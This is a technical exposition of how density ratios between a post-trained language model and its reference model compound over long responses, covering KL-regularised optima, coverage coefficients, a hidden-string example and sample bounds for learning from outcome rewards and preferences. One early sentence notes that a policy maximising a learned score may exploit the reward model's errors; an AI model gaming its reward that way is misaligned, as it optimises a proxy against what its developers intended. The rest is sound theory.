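# Compounding density ratios over long autoregressive responses

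## How small per-token differences multiply over a long response

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the prompt and the tokens written so far (together, the *prefix*). It then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the prefix, and repeats until the response ends. Developers first train the model to predict existing text. They then adjust it in a second stage, called post-training, to improve its responses by some measure, such as human preference or the share of maths answers that are correct.

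In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In post-training, the actions are tokens, or whole responses if each response is treated as a single choice. The *reference policy*, or base model, is the model from which post-training starts, and the target policy is the one it aims for. Many guarantees about how much data post-training needs depend on how far apart these two policies are. This distance is usually measured by the probability that the target policy gives to a response, divided by the probability that the reference policy gives to it. The ratio is awkward to use for long responses because a response's probability is a product with one factor per token. The ratio is therefore also a product, and ten thousand factors slightly above one multiply to an enormous number.

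### Rewards, the KL penalty and what a sample is

To measure quality, developers can have people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, then train a second network, the reward model, to give the picked response the higher score. When a program can judge the response, for instance by checking its final answer against the known one, the program supplies the reward directly. A single score for the finished response is an *outcome reward*.

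A policy that maximises a learned score and nothing else may end up exploiting the reward model's errors. That is the reason, in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for adding a penalty on distance from the reference policy. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: draw responses from the new policy π, take the natural logarithm of the ratio between π and the reference policy π₀ for each, and average. The objective is then

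J(π) = average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the positive number β sets the price of drifting. The policy that maximises J is the *KL-regularised optimum*. A large β keeps it close to π₀, which, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), also keeps it near the region where the reward model had its training data.

"Sample efficiency" can mean several things in this setting. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) separately counts prompts, reward queries (requests for a score on one response) and calls to a routine that draws a response from a model. These counts can differ widely, because an algorithm may draw thousands of responses and request scores for only two. Scores are the main expense when they come from people or from slow formal verification, while draws take computing time. A method can need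 few scores but far too many draws to be practical, so a claim of efficiency means little unless it specifies the count.

Suppose the density ratio is at most C, meaning that no response is more than C times as likely under the target policy as under the reference policy. Then any group of responses with probability q under the target policy has probability at least q/C under the reference policy, so getting one of them from the reference policy takes at most C/q draws on average. This bound is inconvenient but usable when C is 100, and too large to be useful when C is 10^43.

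### From one token to the whole response

Let x be the prompt, y a response of H tokens, yₜ its token number t, and sₜ the prefix just before that token. Then

π(y | x) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | sₜ), with t running from 1 to H,

and the same holds for π₀. Dividing one by the other gives

π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) = ∏ₜ [ π(yₜ | sₜ) / π₀(yₜ | sₜ) ].

The left side is the *sequence-level ratio*, and each factor on the right is a *token-level ratio*. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the sequence-level log-ratio is the sum of the token-level log-ratios.

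Averaging that sum over responses from π gives the chain rule for KL divergence. For a fixed prefix, the average of the next token's log-ratio under π is by definition the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that prefix. Hence

KL(π ‖ π₀) = ∑ₜ average over sₜ of KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ π₀(· | sₜ) ),

where the prefixes come from π, the policy under training, and not from the reference policy. This is why training code can charge the penalty token by token while the reward arrives only at the end.

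At a token-level ratio of 1.01, the target policy assigns a token a probability one per cent higher than the reference policy does, a difference nobody would notice in a single sentence. Reasoning models routinely produce responses of 10,000 tokens, and if every token has this ratio, the ratio for the whole response is 1.01^10,000, or about 10^43.

Foster and colleagues define two worst-case summaries. The *sequence-level coverage coefficient* is the largest sequence-level ratio over all prompts and responses. The *token-level coverage coefficient* is the largest token-level ratio over all prefixes and next tokens. If the token-level coefficient is C, the sequence-level one is at most C^H for responses of H tokens. Foster and colleagues note that the token-level coefficient can be at most 2 while the sequence-level one is at least 2^H. The coefficients are exactly 2 and 2^H when the reference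 policy picks each of H binary tokens with equal probability and the target policy always writes one particular string. The sequence-level coefficient reaches C^H only if every token in some response has the maximal ratio. If the target policy doubles the probability of one opening token and then copies the reference policy, both coefficients are 2 at any length.

Typical responses may have density ratios far below the worst case. At any prefix, the token-level ratios average to 1 under the reference policy because the target policy's probabilities sum to one. If one token has a ratio of 1.01, another token at that prefix must therefore have a ratio below 1. Suppose the reference policy splits evenly between two tokens at every prefix, and the target policy gives one of them 0.505 and the other 0.495. The response consisting only of favoured tokens has the ratio of 10^43 from above, but the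 KL divergence is only about 0.00005 per token, or 0.5 over all 10,000. For a response drawn from the target policy, the log-ratio is roughly normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, so the ratio exceeds 20 in under one per cent of responses and exceeds 100 in about one of 50,000. A sample-size bound based on the largest ratio would be enormous, even though the two policies are close for nearly every purpose.

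So the maximum, the mean and the tail of the same log-ratio can give very different impressions. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) make this point about pre-training in *The Coverage Principle*, where the ratio compares the data distribution with the trained model. KL divergence is the mean of the log-ratio, and their *coverage profile*, the probability under the data distribution that the ratio is at least N, describes its tail. The variance of the ratio when it is used to weight old samples is another summary. Chen and colleagues also observe that the mean generally grows with the response length H, even when the loss per token is modest, because the losses add up over the sequence.

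### Why the KL-regularised optimum has a cap

There is one important target policy whose sequence-level ratio does not grow with length at all. Fix a prompt and let r(y) be the outcome reward. Write Z for the average of exp(r(y)/β) over responses from the reference policy, and define

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Solving this for r(y) and substituting into the objective gives J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the unique maximiser. The derivation is classical, and Zhang (2026) states it for any score and any starting distribution in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*.

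The ratio is therefore exp(r(y)/β) / Z. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the numerator is at most exp(R/β), and Z is at least 1 because it is an average of numbers that are all at least 1. The sequence-level coverage coefficient of the KL-regularised optimum is therefore at most exp(R/β), which does not depend on the response length H. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the bound is exp(10), about 22,000, for a response of ten tokens or of a million.

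This looks hard to square with a product of H factors, and it helps to see what the factors are. For any prefix s, let M(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways in which the reference policy might complete s. At the bare prompt M equals Z; at a finished response it equals exp(r(y)/β), since nothing is left to average over. To find the optimum's probability of writing token a after s, add up π* over every response that begins with s followed by a, and divide by the same sum for every response that begins with s. The reference policy's probability of s cancels, as does Z, and what remains is

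π*(a | s) / π₀(a | s) = M(s followed by a) / M(s).

Each token-level ratio is thus a quotient of successive conditional averages. When the quotients along a response are multiplied, every intermediate M appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator, so it cancels. Only the last numerator and the first denominator remain, and the product telescopes to exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Zhang does the same computation in logarithms, assuming that the current prefix and the chosen token determine the next prefix and that the reward arrives only at the end. Plain text generation with an outcome reward satisfies both conditions. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) gives the summed form and labels it "standard".

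The token-level log-ratios of the optimum may rise and fall along a response, but their sum cannot exceed R/β, which is 10 in the example. A ratio of 1.01 at every token reaches this limit after about 1,005 tokens. Over 10,000 tokens, the geometric mean of the ratios cannot exceed about 1.001. The bound C^H does not reflect this limit because it allows every token to have the largest ratio found at any token, as if prospects could keep improving by the same factor.

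When the reward is either 1 or 0, the ratio has a second cap. If the reference policy succeeds on the prompt with probability p, then Z is at least p · exp(1/β), so the ratio is at most 1/p however small β becomes. With a success rate of one in ten, for example, no response becomes more than ten times as likely. Response length affects this cap only to the extent that it lowers p.

### Where growth with length comes back

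The derivation assumed a reward with a fixed upper bound, a fixed β, the exact optimum as the target, and no randomness beyond the policy's own sampling. If any of these assumptions fails, the density ratio can again grow with response length.

The cap is higher when rewards add up over tokens. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proves that with a reward between 0 and 1 at each of H steps, and deterministic transitions, the cap becomes exp(H/β). This is the old cap with R = H, and it is exponential in length. Liu cites an earlier analysis that bounds each step separately and multiplies the bounds, which gives a much larger cap of exp(H(H+1)/β). The exponent is quadratic in H because the bound on each step has to allow for all the reward still to come, so multiplying the bounds counts the same future reward again at every step. For H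 = 10 and β = 1, Liu's cap is about 22,000 and the multiplied one is about 10^48.

Shrinking β also raises the cap. Rege (2026), in *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training*, builds a family of problems in which only one response earns a reward, and the reference policy gives that response probability q₀, which falls exponentially with length. Rege sets the reward to β · log(4/q₀), so that the KL-regularised optimum writes the rewarded response about 80 per cent of the time. With a smaller reward, the optimum would hardly differ from the reference policy and there would be nothing to learn. R/β therefore has to grow in proportion to length, and the cap, 4/q₀, grows exponentially. Repeated training can unintentionally shrink the effective β. In Zhang's method, the penalty is relative to the policy that collected the latest data instead of the original base model. If each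 step is solved exactly at the level of whole responses, k steps lead to the same policy as one step from the original base model with β/k, and the cap relative to that base model rises to exp(kR/β).

The target may also be a policy that always writes one specified solution y. A guarantee about matching that policy involves the ratio 1/π₀(y | x). If the reference policy gives each of the solution's 1,000 tokens probability 0.9, the ratio is about 10^46. Much of that size comes from requiring one exact wording. When many responses count as correct, the target can instead be the reference policy restricted to its correct responses. This target is equally successful, and its ratio is only 1/p, where p is the probability that the reference policy responds correctly.

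A trained network only approximates π*, so its token-level ratios need not be quotients of conditional averages. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* includes the same warning about arbitrary scorers with its proof. If the network's log-ratio is off by 0.01 in the same direction at each of 10,000 tokens, the sequence-level ratio is off by a factor of about 10^43. If the errors instead have independent random signs, they mostly cancel and leave a typical factor of about e. Which case better describes real networks is an empirical question that the cap on π* does not help answer.

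Randomness outside the policy breaks the telescoping. In one of Liu's examples, chance decides when an episode ends. There are two actions, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy picks each with probability 0.5. At β = 1 the optimal policy picks the rewarded action with probability 0.73, so each repetition of that action multiplies the ratio by 1.46. An episode can last any number of steps, so the ratio has no upper limit. Random outcomes have a similar effect. In another of Liu's examples, an action leads with equal probability to a large reward or to the next state in a chain. The optimal policy favours the action because of the large reward, so the ratio is multiplied by a factor above 1 each time the action is taken, and it doesn't fall when the reward is missed. The ratio therefore keeps growing in an episode that keeps missing the reward.

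Liu shows that a weaker guarantee still holds. With H now standing for the expected length, an event of probability p under the optimum has probability at least exp(−2.75H/β) · p^(1+6H/β) under the reference policy. At β = 6H, an event with a 1 in 100 chance under the optimum has at least about a 1 in 16,000 chance under the reference policy. This weaker guarantee is necessary for a model that calls tools with unpredictable outputs, but not for ordinary text generation.

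### The hidden-string example

A toy problem with one prompt and one unknown correct string of H binary tokens illustrates these quantities. The reference policy picks each token uniformly at random, so it carries no information about the correct string and produces it with probability 2^−H. In the *partial-credit version*, the reward is the share of tokens that match the correct string. In the *full-string version*, the reward is 1 for the whole correct string and 0 for anything else. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the cap exp(1/β) applies to both.

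Under partial credit, the exponential of the reward splits into one factor per position, so the optimum draws the tokens independently, each correct with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/(Hβ))). In the full-string version, M(s) is essentially 1 for any prefix containing a mistake. For a correct prefix with m tokens left, M(s) is 1 + 2^−m · (exp(1/β) − 1). The table gives the values for H = 100 and β = 0.1.

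| Under the KL-regularised optimum | Partial-credit version | Full-string version |
|---|---|---|
| Largest token-level ratio | 1.05 | just under 2 |
| Sequence-level ratio of the correct string | about 131 | about 22,000 |
| Probability of the correct string | about 10^−28 | about 2 × 10^−26 |
| Average share of correct tokens | 52.5% | 50% |

The full-string column shows the telescoping. Along the correct string, the token-level ratio is almost exactly 1 for the first 80 or so tokens, rises through about 1.6 when 14 tokens remain, and is close to 2 from then on. A budget of 10 allows roughly 14 doublings. Raising the token-level coefficient to the power H would give 2^100, or about 10^30, whereas the actual value is 22,000.

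The last two rows show that both optima are nearly useless as solutions to the task at this β. The cap holds because the penalty keeps the policy too close to the reference to solve the problem. For the full-string optimum to write the correct string half the time, β has to fall to 1/(H log 2), about 0.014 for H = 100, which brings the ratio back to about 2^99. A small coverage coefficient for the KL-regularised optimum is therefore useful only if that optimum also performs the task well, which depends on how often the reference policy already succeeds.

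A large ratio also doesn't determine by itself how many scores a learner needs. For the policy that always writes the correct string, the sequence-level ratio is 2^H in both versions. But under partial credit, a learner who may submit any string can start from an arbitrary one, change one token at a time, and see from each new score whether the change was right, so 101 scores are enough for H = 100. The partial-credit version is called OneMax and has long been a standard test problem in the theory of search heuristics. About 2H/log H scores suffice for long strings, according to *Reducing the Arity in Unbiased Black-Box Complexity* (2012).

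The full-string version is also a standard problem there, called Needle. Each wrong guess rules out one string and reveals nothing else, so no strategy beats trying strings in random order without repetition. The survey *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) gives the expected number of tries for a set of S candidates as (S + 1)/2. For binary strings of length H, this is 2^(H−1) + 0.5, which is the figure in *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021). At H = 100, it is about 6 × 10^29.

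Variants of the full-string problem also appear in work on language models. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) assumes one correct response per prompt and k possible tokens at each position, so a uniform policy succeeds with probability k^−H, but it adds features that let a learner generalise across prompts. In Rege's family, the reference policy gives the correct next token slightly more probability than the others as long as the prefix is correct, and becomes uniform after the first mistake. A learner that can return to a correct prefix and resample from it can exploit this small difference one token at a time. The plain hidden-string problem has no such difference to exploit, so its difficulty depends on the form of the reward.

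## Learning from stored responses that were scored only as a whole

In the hidden-string problem, the learner could submit any string and see its score. Developers often have only a fixed set of responses, sampled from a model and each scored as a whole by people or a program, and cannot get more scores. Training a policy on such a set is called *offline* reinforcement learning. The model that wrote the responses is the *data policy*, μ, and is often the reference policy itself. The developer wants to know how well a different policy, π, would score.

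In the theory, a policy observes a state at each of H steps and picks an action, which leads to the next state. The record of all states and actions is a *trajectory*. Each action earns a reward that depends on the state, and the trajectory's score is the sum of these rewards. The learner has *process rewards* if the collection contains each of these rewards, but if it contains only the sum, the learner has to work out which steps earned it. For some years, theorists believed that learning from only the sum could require an amount of data exponential in H.

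### Why coverage of whole trajectories seemed necessary

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) studies datasets in which people compared pairs of trajectories. Its algorithm keeps every reward function that explains the comparisons almost as well as the best one. It then picks the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the data policy μ across those functions. In the worst case, the number of comparisons it needs is proportional to the largest value of π(τ)/μ(τ) over all trajectories τ. For text, this is the sequence-level coverage coefficient with μ in place of the reference policy.

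They also gave an example in which a weaker kind of coverage, that of each action separately, is not enough. Each trajectory consists of H actions, a or b, and the state never changes. Every stored trajectory has a single b, in the last place or the next-to-last equally often. The reward function gives a point either for each a in the last two places or for each b there. In both cases, each action of the best policy appears in its place in at least half of the data. But every stored trajectory ends in ab or ba, so it earns exactly one point under either function, and either trajectory in a comparison is equally likely to be preferred. No amount of data can therefore show whether to end with aa or bb, and the wrong choice earns zero points instead of two.

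Zhan and colleagues concluded that, without further assumptions (about the structure of the reward, for instance), learning from trajectory comparisons requires coverage of whole trajectories. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still cites their lower bound as showing that such coverage is essential.

### Counting visits to states

Researchers in the neighbouring field of off-policy evaluation, who estimate a policy's average reward from another policy's data, had already found a way to avoid trajectory ratios. The straightforward method multiplies each stored trajectory's score by π(τ)/μ(τ), and the variance of the result can grow exponentially with H. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, cite several groups that studied this problem, including Liu, Li, Tang and Zhou in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*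 (2018). The remedy is to weight each step separately, by how much more often π visits the state and takes the action than μ does. If many trajectories pass through a state, its weight can be moderate even though each of those trajectories has an extreme ratio.

The two ways of counting give two coefficients. *Trajectory concentrability* is

C_traj = the largest value of π(τ) / μ(τ) over all trajectories τ,

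and *state-action concentrability* is

C_sa is the largest value of P_π(state s and action a at step t) / P_μ(state s and action a at step t) over all t, s and a.

The probability of a state-action pair is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories through it. A ratio of two sums cannot exceed the largest ratio of their terms, so C_sa is never larger than C_traj, and it can be far smaller. In the hidden-string example, with a uniform data policy and a π that always writes the correct string, C_traj is 2^H, but C_sa is 2 if the state is only the position.

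C_sa compares how likely each policy is to reach a state and then take an action, whereas the token-level coverage coefficient takes the prefix as given. A state that μ rarely reaches can therefore make C_sa large even if both policies behave identically there.

Weighting each step by its own ratio requires a reward for each step. When a response has only a total score, there are no step rewards to multiply by the ratios. Jia and colleagues removed this obstacle.

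### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia and colleagues use ordinary least squares. The learner has a set of candidate functions that assign a reward to each state-action pair. For each candidate, it adds up the predicted rewards along every stored trajectory, subtracts the recorded score and squares the difference. It keeps the candidate with the smallest total squared difference. Jia and colleagues fit this function on half of the collection and use it to fill in the missing step rewards on the other half. Any offline algorithm that needs process rewards can then train on that second half.

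The partial-credit hidden string shows how scores for whole responses can reveal the right token at each position. If H is 100 and the data policy picks each token at random, one can find out whether token 17 should be 0 or 1 by comparing the average score of all stored responses with a 1 in that place to the average for those with a 0. The right token raises the score by 0.01. The other 99 tokens add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05, which averaging reduces. With 1,600 stored responses, the difference between the averages is four standard errors. That is enough to get all 100 tokens right with a probability above 99 per cent, using the same responses for every position.

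The main theorem of Jia and colleagues covers the general case. Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1, that the true reward function is among K candidates, and that the collection contains n trajectories. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted function misjudges the average score of any policy π by at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √( C_sa · log(K/δ) / n ).

Reaching accuracy ε therefore takes about H³ · C_sa · log(K/δ) / ε² trajectories, which is polynomial in length as long as C_sa is. The bound is loose. For the partial-credit problem with ε = 0.1, it is about 10^10 even without its constant, compared with 1,600 for simple averaging. But the sequence-level ratio in that problem is 2^100, or about 10^30, and the theorem is meant to rule out numbers of that kind.

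The learner fixes the fitted rewards before running the offline algorithm, which may return any policy π in its class. The guarantee for the final policy therefore involves the largest C_sa over the whole class. Jia and colleagues also describe a pessimistic variant that fits a separate reward function for each policy it considers and needs good coverage of only the best policy.

#### Why errors cannot cancel out of sight

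Let f be the true reward minus the fitted reward at each step. Least squares makes the total of f small along trajectories from μ, but the developer cares about trajectories from π. An early error of +0.5 and a late error of −0.5 cancel in the stored totals, but they might not cancel under π, which might combine the early part of one trajectory with the late part of another. The *Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma* of Jia and colleagues shows that the mean squared total error under π is at most about H³ · C_sa times the mean squared total error under μ, up to logarithmic factors.

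The proof relies on the Markov property, which makes the future independent of the past given the current state. Among stored trajectories through a state that μ visits often, the error before the state is therefore independent of the error after it, so their variances add. If the total error is almost always close to zero, both variances must be small. Nearly every route into the state then has about the same accumulated error, say +0.5, and nearly every route out has about −0.5. The errors also cancel for a new policy that passes through the state, whichever of these routes it combines. States without this property are rare under μ, and π visits them at most C_sa times as often. Along the remaining states, the error at each step is close to the difference between the typical accumulated errors at its two ends, so the sum telescopes, much as the log-ratios of the KL-regularised optimum do.

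The fitted step rewards may still be wrong. A function that adds 0.1 to the rewards of both actions at step 1 and subtracts 0.1 from both at step 2 fits the totals perfectly. It also evaluates every policy correctly, because the two errors cancel whichever actions the policy takes.

The same reasoning shows how the counterexample of Zhan and colleagues is consistent with the lemma, though this is an inference from the two proofs. In their data, the last two actions always differ, although the state never changes. A policy that sees only this state would have to choose the two actions independently, and would sometimes end with aa or bb. The lemma assumes that the data came from such a policy, but their data cannot have. Adding the previous action to the state would satisfy this assumption, but then the data would never contain action a in a state where the previous action was also a, so C_sa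 would be infinite. The two results differ in whether the data policy may use information that the state leaves out, which matters a good deal for language models.

#### How much the totals really cost

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, use a sharper version of the lemma, which they credit to Yuan and colleagues. It bounds the square of the average error under π by H · C_sa times the mean squared error under μ. To see where the two factors come from, let A be, for each state and action, the change in the expected total error from taking that action there instead of letting μ choose. Under μ, these changes average to zero at each step and are uncorrelated across steps, so their mean squares add up to no more than the mean squared total error. The average error under π differs from the average under μ by the sum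 of A over the pairs that π visits. Each term concerns a single state-action pair, so switching from μ to π introduces a factor of C_sa rather than a product of ratios along the trajectory, and summing H terms introduces a factor of H.

With this tool, Ren and Xie determine almost exactly how many trajectories are needed to learn from outcome rewards. In their setting, each step earns between 0 and 1, so the total can be as large as H, and the recorded score is a noisy number whose average is the total. About H⁴ · C_sa / ε² trajectories are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and some problems with C_sa ≤ 2 require H⁴/ε². These hard problems have one state per step and two actions, like the partial-credit string with a noisy score. Rescaling the total to lie between 0 and 1 turns H⁴ into H², which improves on the H³ of Jia and colleagues. For process rewards, Ren and Xie give H³/ε² on their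 original scale, so by their estimates, recording only the total multiplies the number of trajectories needed by H.

### Preferences and direct preference optimisation

Human comparisons between trajectories provide even less information than total rewards. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a trajectory whose reward is higher by Δ wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)). This probability depends only on the difference in reward, so a learner can at best recover the reward up to a constant, which is enough to rank policies. Jia and colleagues replace least squares with maximum likelihood and obtain a similar bound, again with C_sa in place of the trajectory coefficient.

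The new bound has an extra factor of R · exp(2R), where R is the largest possible total reward. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of this factor, and exp(4R) is 55 for R = 1 but about 2 × 10^17 for R = 10. Jia and colleagues regard the exponential dependence on R as inherent in the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, when two total rewards differ by 10, the worse trajectory wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a dataset of realistic size can hardly distinguish a difference of 10 from one of 12. If every step can earn a point, R equals the length H, and the bound is exponential in length. Zhan and colleagues had already pointed out this danger for rewards that accumulate.

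Ren and Xie state that their preference bound has the same leading dependence on H as their bound for totals, "up to preference-model constants", but those constants also depend on H. In their setting the total can reach H. If a difference of one point counts as Δ = 1, the constants multiply the number of comparisons by about 5 × 10^43 for H = 100. The factor stays polynomial only if people become less sensitive to a single point as trajectories get longer, so that the largest possible Δ remains fixed.

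Direct preference optimisation (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the KL-regularised optimal policy gives the reward as β · log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) plus a constant, so every policy π implies a reward function. DPO picks the policy whose implied rewards best fit the comparisons. Earlier analyses of DPO relied on trajectory-level coverage, but Jia and colleagues prove a bound that uses the largest C_sa over the policy class.

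For this result, they assume that log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) lies between −R/β and R/β for every policy in the class and every trajectory. This implies that C_traj is at most exp(R/β) for responses of any length. The theorem therefore improves on exp(R/β), which can be large when β is small, but not on anything exponential in H. The KL-regularised optimum automatically satisfies the assumption, but many other policies that a network can represent may not.

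### What counts as a state in text

The benefit of C_sa comes from trajectories that separate and later meet in a common state. This never happens in the standard description of text generation, where the state is the whole prefix, because once two responses differ, their prefixes differ from then on. The last prefix and the last token together form the complete response, so the probability of the last state-action pair is the probability of the response, and C_sa equals C_traj.

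In their discussion of DPO, Jia and colleagues concede that state-action concentrability "essentially reduces to" trajectory-level concentrability for token-level language models. They name robotics as a field where their bound can be much tighter, although their introduction motivates the work with reasoning in language models. When states are full prefixes, their general theorem gives a slightly worse bound than the naive one because of its additional factor of H^(3/2).

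A coarser description of the prefix can restore the gain if it still works as a state. The description must determine the reward of each possible next token and, together with that token, the next description. The data policy must also choose its tokens based only on the description, and the learner must use candidate reward functions that depend on the prefix only through its description.

For the hidden string, C_sa under each description follows directly from the definitions. The data policy is uniform, and π always writes the correct string.

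| Reward | State | Do step rewards add up to the score? | C_sa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | Full prefix | Yes | 2^H |
| Partial credit | Position only | Yes | 2 |
| Full string | Position only | No | 2 |
| Full string | Position and "correct so far" | Yes | 2^H |

Under partial credit, the state only needs to record the position. Every response passes through position t, and half of the stored responses have the correct token there, so the ratio is 2 at any length. The full-string reward needs a larger state because it is not a sum of separate rewards for each position. Changing one token of the correct string lowers the score from 1 to 0, so under such a sum, changing two tokens would lower it to −1, but the actual score is 0. The state must therefore also record whether all tokens so far are correct. With this extra bit, the step rewards add up to the score, since a correct last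 token receives the whole point if all earlier tokens are correct. But the data policy gets all tokens before the last one correct with probability 2^−(H−1), and it then writes the correct last token half of the time, so C_sa is 2^H.

That description has only two states per position, instead of up to 2^(H−1) prefixes, but the coefficient is unchanged. Merging states helps only if the data policy often reaches the merged states that matter.

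Ren and Xie prove a lower bound for nearly the same problem, in which each step succeeds or fails and the score is 1 only if every step succeeds. An average loss below 1/8 can require at least 2^(H−2) stored trajectories, about 3 × 10^29 for H = 100, even though transitions are deterministic and C_sa is at most 2. C_sa stays small because they leave "correct so far" out of the state and let the score be a product of step rewards. Including "correct so far" in the state would make the score a sum of step rewards but the coefficient exponential. The theorem of Jia and colleagues gives no useful bound under either description.

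To measure how much information about the step rewards is lost in the score, Ren and Xie compare two candidate reward functions. They divide the mean squared difference between the step rewards, summed over steps, by the mean squared difference between the scores. Suppose each function gives one point for each token that matches its own candidate string, and the two strings differ in every position. The ratio is 1 if the score is the sum of the points, and H · 2^(H−1) if it is their product, because the two functions then give different scores to only two of the 2^H possible responses.

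This limits what the work of Jia and colleagues implies for the debate on checking reasoning step by step. They suggest that any practical advantage of process supervision probably comes from weaknesses in algorithms, because the statistical difference is only polynomial. But they compare observing a sum of rewards with observing its individual terms. If a reward arrives only at the end, the terms are zeros followed by the score, and the process record adds nothing. A person who marks each step as right or wrong provides much more information. In the full-string problem, a single stored response with such marks reveals the entire string, since a wrong binary token has only one alternative. Ren and Xie note that work on step-by-step reward models for mathematics in effect requires every step to be correct, which is the product case.

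Among real reasoning traces, a board game in text form is a favourable case for finding a useful coarser state, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position and the result depends only on how play continues from there. But a language model that plays the game reads the full transcript and may choose differently after different move orders, which would violate the condition on the data policy. Its stored games can then contain the kind of correlation that Zhan and colleagues' counterexample depends on. A useful coarser state is even harder to find for a free-form proof or calculation, because a later step may use any earlier line.

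For responses with a checkable answer, the data policy's success rate p is usually a better guide than any merging of states. When p is moderate, the cap of 1/p on the density ratio is also moderate, and a learner can train on the correct responses in the collection. If p is 10^−9, a collection of a million responses almost certainly contains no correct response to train on.

### When the learner can collect new trajectories

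An online learner collects its own data, so Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, replace C_sa with *coverability*. For a given data distribution, take the largest C_sa over all policies in the class. Coverability is the smallest value this maximum can have under any data distribution, so it depends on the problem rather than on a particular dataset.

The difference is clear in a variant of the full-string problem where the learner can see, after each token, whether the string is still correct. A stored random response then reveals the string only up to its first mistake, and a million of them reveal about the first 20 tokens. An online learner can write the part it knows, guess the rest and see where the first new mistake occurs. Each attempt reveals at least one more token, so 100 attempts are enough for H = 100. Offline, C_sa is still 2^H, but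 coverability is at most 4, because a distribution can be spread evenly over two states and two tokens at each position. Without this feedback, the state has to be the full prefix. Coverability is then 2^H, because any of the 2^H strings may be the target and a distribution must give each of them a share.

With scores between 0 and 1, Chen, Jia and colleagues need about C_cov · d · H³ / ε² trajectories, up to logarithmic factors, where C_cov is coverability and d measures the size of the learner's classes of candidate functions. These classes must contain good approximations to the true reward and to the *value function*, which gives the expected future reward from each state and action. They must also be able to represent the result of working backwards one step from any candidate.

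In each round, the algorithm chooses a reward function and a value function together, looking for two functions that predict a high total from the start and are consistent with each other and with the scores so far. It then follows the resulting policy for the first t steps and a fixed policy for the rest, once for every t. The algorithm must choose the two functions together because a learner that first fits the rewards and then plans optimistically with them may never collect the data that would correct the fit. In the worst case, it never finds a good policy. The offline method of Jia and colleagues can use separate stages because it assumes that the collection already covers what π will do.

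When transitions are deterministic, as in text, a simpler algorithm works. The reward of a step is then the value before it minus the value after it, so a candidate value function can predict the total reward without a separate reward model. Its bound has H⁴ instead of H³ and uses a slightly stricter form of coverability. The bound for a version that learns from pairwise comparisons has the same order as the main bound, apart from constants that depend on the comparison model. None of these versions helps with an arbitrary hidden string in plain text, because coverability there is exponential in H.

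Chen, Jia and colleagues also construct a problem in which learning from outcome rewards takes exponentially more trajectories than learning from process rewards, even though each trajectory has only two steps. The learner knows the transitions, and each step's reward is a fixed function of a weighted sum of d features with unknown weights. Existing algorithms that use process rewards find a policy within ε of the best in about d²/ε² trajectories. Any algorithm that sees only the total reward needs a number of trajectories exponential in d to come within 0.1 of the best with probability 3/4.

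The sum of two rewards can be less informative than one of them alone. Suppose the first reward is x, which would be informative everywhere, and the second is max(0, −x). Their total is x + max(0, −x) = max(0, x), which is flat at zero whenever x is negative. With a suitable threshold in place of zero, and with many features, the total is flat for nearly every action. The learner then has to search for the rare direction in which the total rises, and the number of clearly different directions grows exponentially with d. Chen, Jia and colleagues prove hardness by relating their problem to a known search problem of this type.

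Their upper bound still holds here, because coverability in this problem is also exponential in d. A learner with process rewards does not need coverage of every direction, since it can infer the weights from a few actions and extrapolate to the others. A learner that sees only total rewards cannot do this. The problem has H = 2, so it involves no long product of ratios, and learning from outcome rewards can therefore require exponentially many samples even when responses are short.

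## Searching for better responses online with a reference model

The online bounds in the previous section were on the number of trajectories, each of which came with a score. Foster and colleagues count scores and samples from the model separately, and ask which of the two counts has to grow with the sequence-level coverage coefficient.

In their setting, scores lie between 0 and R, and the learner must find a policy whose KL-regularised objective is within ε of the maximum. Let C be the sequence-level coverage coefficient of the KL-regularised optimum; C is at most exp(R/β).

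### Policies that are linear in fixed features

A learner that knows nothing about how the rewards of different responses are related can only try them one by one. Foster and colleagues supply the relation through features. A fixed function φ turns each prompt and response into a list of d numbers, and the policy with weights θ is

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ / β),

where ⟨θ, φ⟩ is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. These are the *linear softmax* policies. With all weights at zero, the formula gives the reference policy. If the reward is itself a weighted sum of the features, the KL-regularised optimum belongs to the class, since its formula has the reward in the same place. Foster and colleagues motivate the class as a model of a network in which training changes only the last layer.

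The learner can access responses and their features only through a *sampling oracle*, which takes a prompt and returns one response together with its features. The weak oracle draws only from the reference policy, while the strong one draws from any policy in the class. With either oracle, the learner has no information about the features of a response it has never drawn.

### Three methods and their costs

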